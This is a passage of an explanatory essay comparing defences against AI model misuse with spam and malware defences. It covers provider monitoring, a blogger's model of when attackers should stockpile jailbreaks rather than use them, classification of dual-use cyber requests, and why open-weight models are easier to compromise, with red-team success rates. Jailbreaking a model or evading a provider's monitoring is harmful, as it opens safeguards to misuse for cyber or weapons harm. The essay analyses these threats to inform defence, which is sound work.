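Providers can look for misuse themselves. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Such searches depend on records of what users wrote. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it has lost goodwill with customers as a result. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that monitors use automatically without retaining data. That should satisfy more customers, but a provider that keeps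 no conversations can't search past ones for a technique it learns about later.

### Jailbreaks that nobody uses yet

Spammers had to expose their methods to earn anything. The Storm botnet sent almost 350 million messages to make 28 sales, and any of those messages could have helped improve a filter. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can keep it secret, and may have a reason not to use it.

In 2026 the blogger dlscience, in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, put that reason into a simple model. An attacker has found a jailbreak and must decide how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. Waiting is risky because the provider may fix the weakness, or somebody else may report it. The model gives the jailbreak a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/*h*). But waiting also has a benefit, because newer models can do more for him.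 If capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, its value after Δ months is 1 + Δ/τ. The attacker therefore wants to maximise

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if this is negative.

Dlscience estimates τ at about 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown. With that value, the attacker should wait whenever the half-life is longer than about three months.

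| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | the same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |

If attackers behave this way, the attacks providers see today are weaker than the ones they will face later, and tests based on known jailbreaks make safeguards look better than they are. Dlscience adds that some skilled groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models can't do what those groups need.

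However, the incentive to wait is weak for short-lived jailbreaks. With a half-life of six months, waiting improves the expected result by only about a fifth, and small changes to the assumptions remove most of the delay. For example, if the attacker also has a 5% chance each month of getting arrested or losing interest, his best delay falls from 4.4 months to 1.7. The calculation also assumes that he uses the jailbreak at only one time. He could instead use it sparingly now and again later, which is better than waiting unless the early use reveals the jailbreak. The jailbreak's half-life may also not be steady, since a new language model can suddenly make an old jailbreak useless.

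Dlscience thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, by analogy with software exploits, but offers no direct evidence. The post cites an estimate that half of all zero-day software flaws survive for about five years. The analogy is limited because an attacker can test a software flaw on his own computer, while testing a jailbreak on a hosted model exposes it to the provider each time. A provider that fixes weaknesses quickly also shortens *h*, which gives attackers a reason to use jailbreaks rather than stockpile them.

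Private attacks are not entirely new. The malware captured in 2007 and 2008 used simple disguises even though better ones were publicly available, so defenders could not judge attackers' abilities from what they had caught. But one use of a withheld jailbreak might do far more damage than one unfamiliar virus.

### Misusers with nothing to sell

Spammers depended on a few banks to collect their customers' money. The scientists and state-backed groups that Anthropic caught were not selling anything, so no bank could have stopped them by closing an account. The same is true of terrorists. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility.

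The break-even condition still applies to attackers who want something other than money, but the value of a success is harder to state in dollars. A search that costs $14,000 isn't worthwhile for a fraudster who expects to earn $100 from it, but a government that wants a weapon could easily afford it. Making jailbreaks more expensive therefore deters attackers with little money or weak motives, and may leave the most dangerous ones.

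These attackers often have other bottlenecks, though. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and suppliers can check who is buying. Many people who misuse models for cyberattacks do it for money, and some depend on payment methods that police can disrupt. The lesson from the three banks, that defenders should look for whatever an attacker can't easily replace, may still be useful. But for weapons, the model provider usually doesn't control the scarce component, and protecting it is a job for governments and other industries.

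### The same request from two people

People sometimes disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, but hardly anyone wants an advertisement for counterfeit drugs. Requests to a language model about computer security are harder to judge. A company may hire someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that person will ask the model the same questions as a criminal would.

Fable's classifiers sort such requests into four groups.

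| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying past flaws | Allow |

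Anthropic says that in the high-risk group, legitimate and harmful uses differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. Improving the classifier won't solve this if its only input is the text. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who send a particular request are professionals and five are criminals. A filter can block all of them or none, and blocking them all obstructs 19 professionals for each criminal it stops.

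Anthropic tries to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find the rest, because defenders benefit more than attackers from knowing about ordinary vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore has to judge how hard a vulnerability is to find and what competitors' models can do. Neither is visible in the request, and what competitors' models can do changes with every release.

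Providers can get the missing context by checking who their users are. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. By June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more members, those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). The flaw count is Anthropic's own, but it suggests how much useful work a blanket refusal would prevent. In October Anthropic began letting more vetted security professionals use its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

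The problem is smaller in subjects with few legitimate uses, where a strict filter obstructs fewer people. Davies says his team at AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

### What a hosted provider can see

The differences so far mostly favour attackers, but this one favours defenders. Anyone who misuses a hosted model has to do it on the provider's servers, so the provider receives every request, including the failed attempts. A mail provider sees only the finished spam that arrives for its customers, and an antivirus company may not see a new virus until it has infected somebody.

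The provider can also change the system for everybody at once. An antivirus company relies on customers to install its updates, and Rescorla worried about machines whose owners never applied a patch. Anthropic switched Fable off worldwide within hours of the government's order and brought it back with a new classifier for every user. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI report, lists monitoring and access control among the five main kinds of safeguard, and both rely on users reaching the model through the provider.

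A provider can see every request without knowing who sent it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests reach a model through another company's software, so the person typing may have no account with the provider. An attacker can also divide his work among several accounts so that each part looks harmless. Businesses may refuse to let a provider read their data. Seeing every request is still a large advantage, but a provider that uses it has to spend money and loses some of its customers' trust.

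### What open weights take away

These defenses don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, are public. The developer can't see requests or close accounts. Users can leave out any separate classifier and alter the model until it no longer refuses. If the developer finds a weakness later, it can release a better version, but it can't recall the old one.

Davies said that AISI had seen far less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change. According to the published summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though he did not explain in the talk how AISI measured this. At that ratio, an attack that takes seven hours on a hosted model would take 28 minutes on an open-weight one. Even this understates the difference, because once one person has altered a copy and shared it, everyone else only has to download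 it.

Someone with an open-weight model's weights can change the model itself and needn't search for a message that works. Comparisons in which the model is attacked only with messages, as if it were hosted, leave this out. In one such comparison, a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the strongest of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the weakest, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries for a 63% chance of success against GPT-6.1 Terra, and about eight against Nemotron.

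Resistance built into an open-weight model still matters for other reasons. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that a company hosting such a model for its own customers wants it to behave reasonably by default. That company can add its own filters and monitoring, so its customers use something close to a hosted model. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what an altered copy knows. Open weights also help honest users. A business with its own copy keeps its data private, and an order like the one of 12 June could not have switched that copy off overnight.

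Safeguards on the best hosted models keep something valuable out of attackers' reach as long as freely available models are far less capable. FAR.AI similarly concluded from its tests of hosted models that security depends on the weakest capable model an attacker can reach. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes its model's weights, attackers will no longer need to jailbreak Fable for cyberattacks, and most new jailbreaks for that purpose will rate zero on Anthropic's scale.
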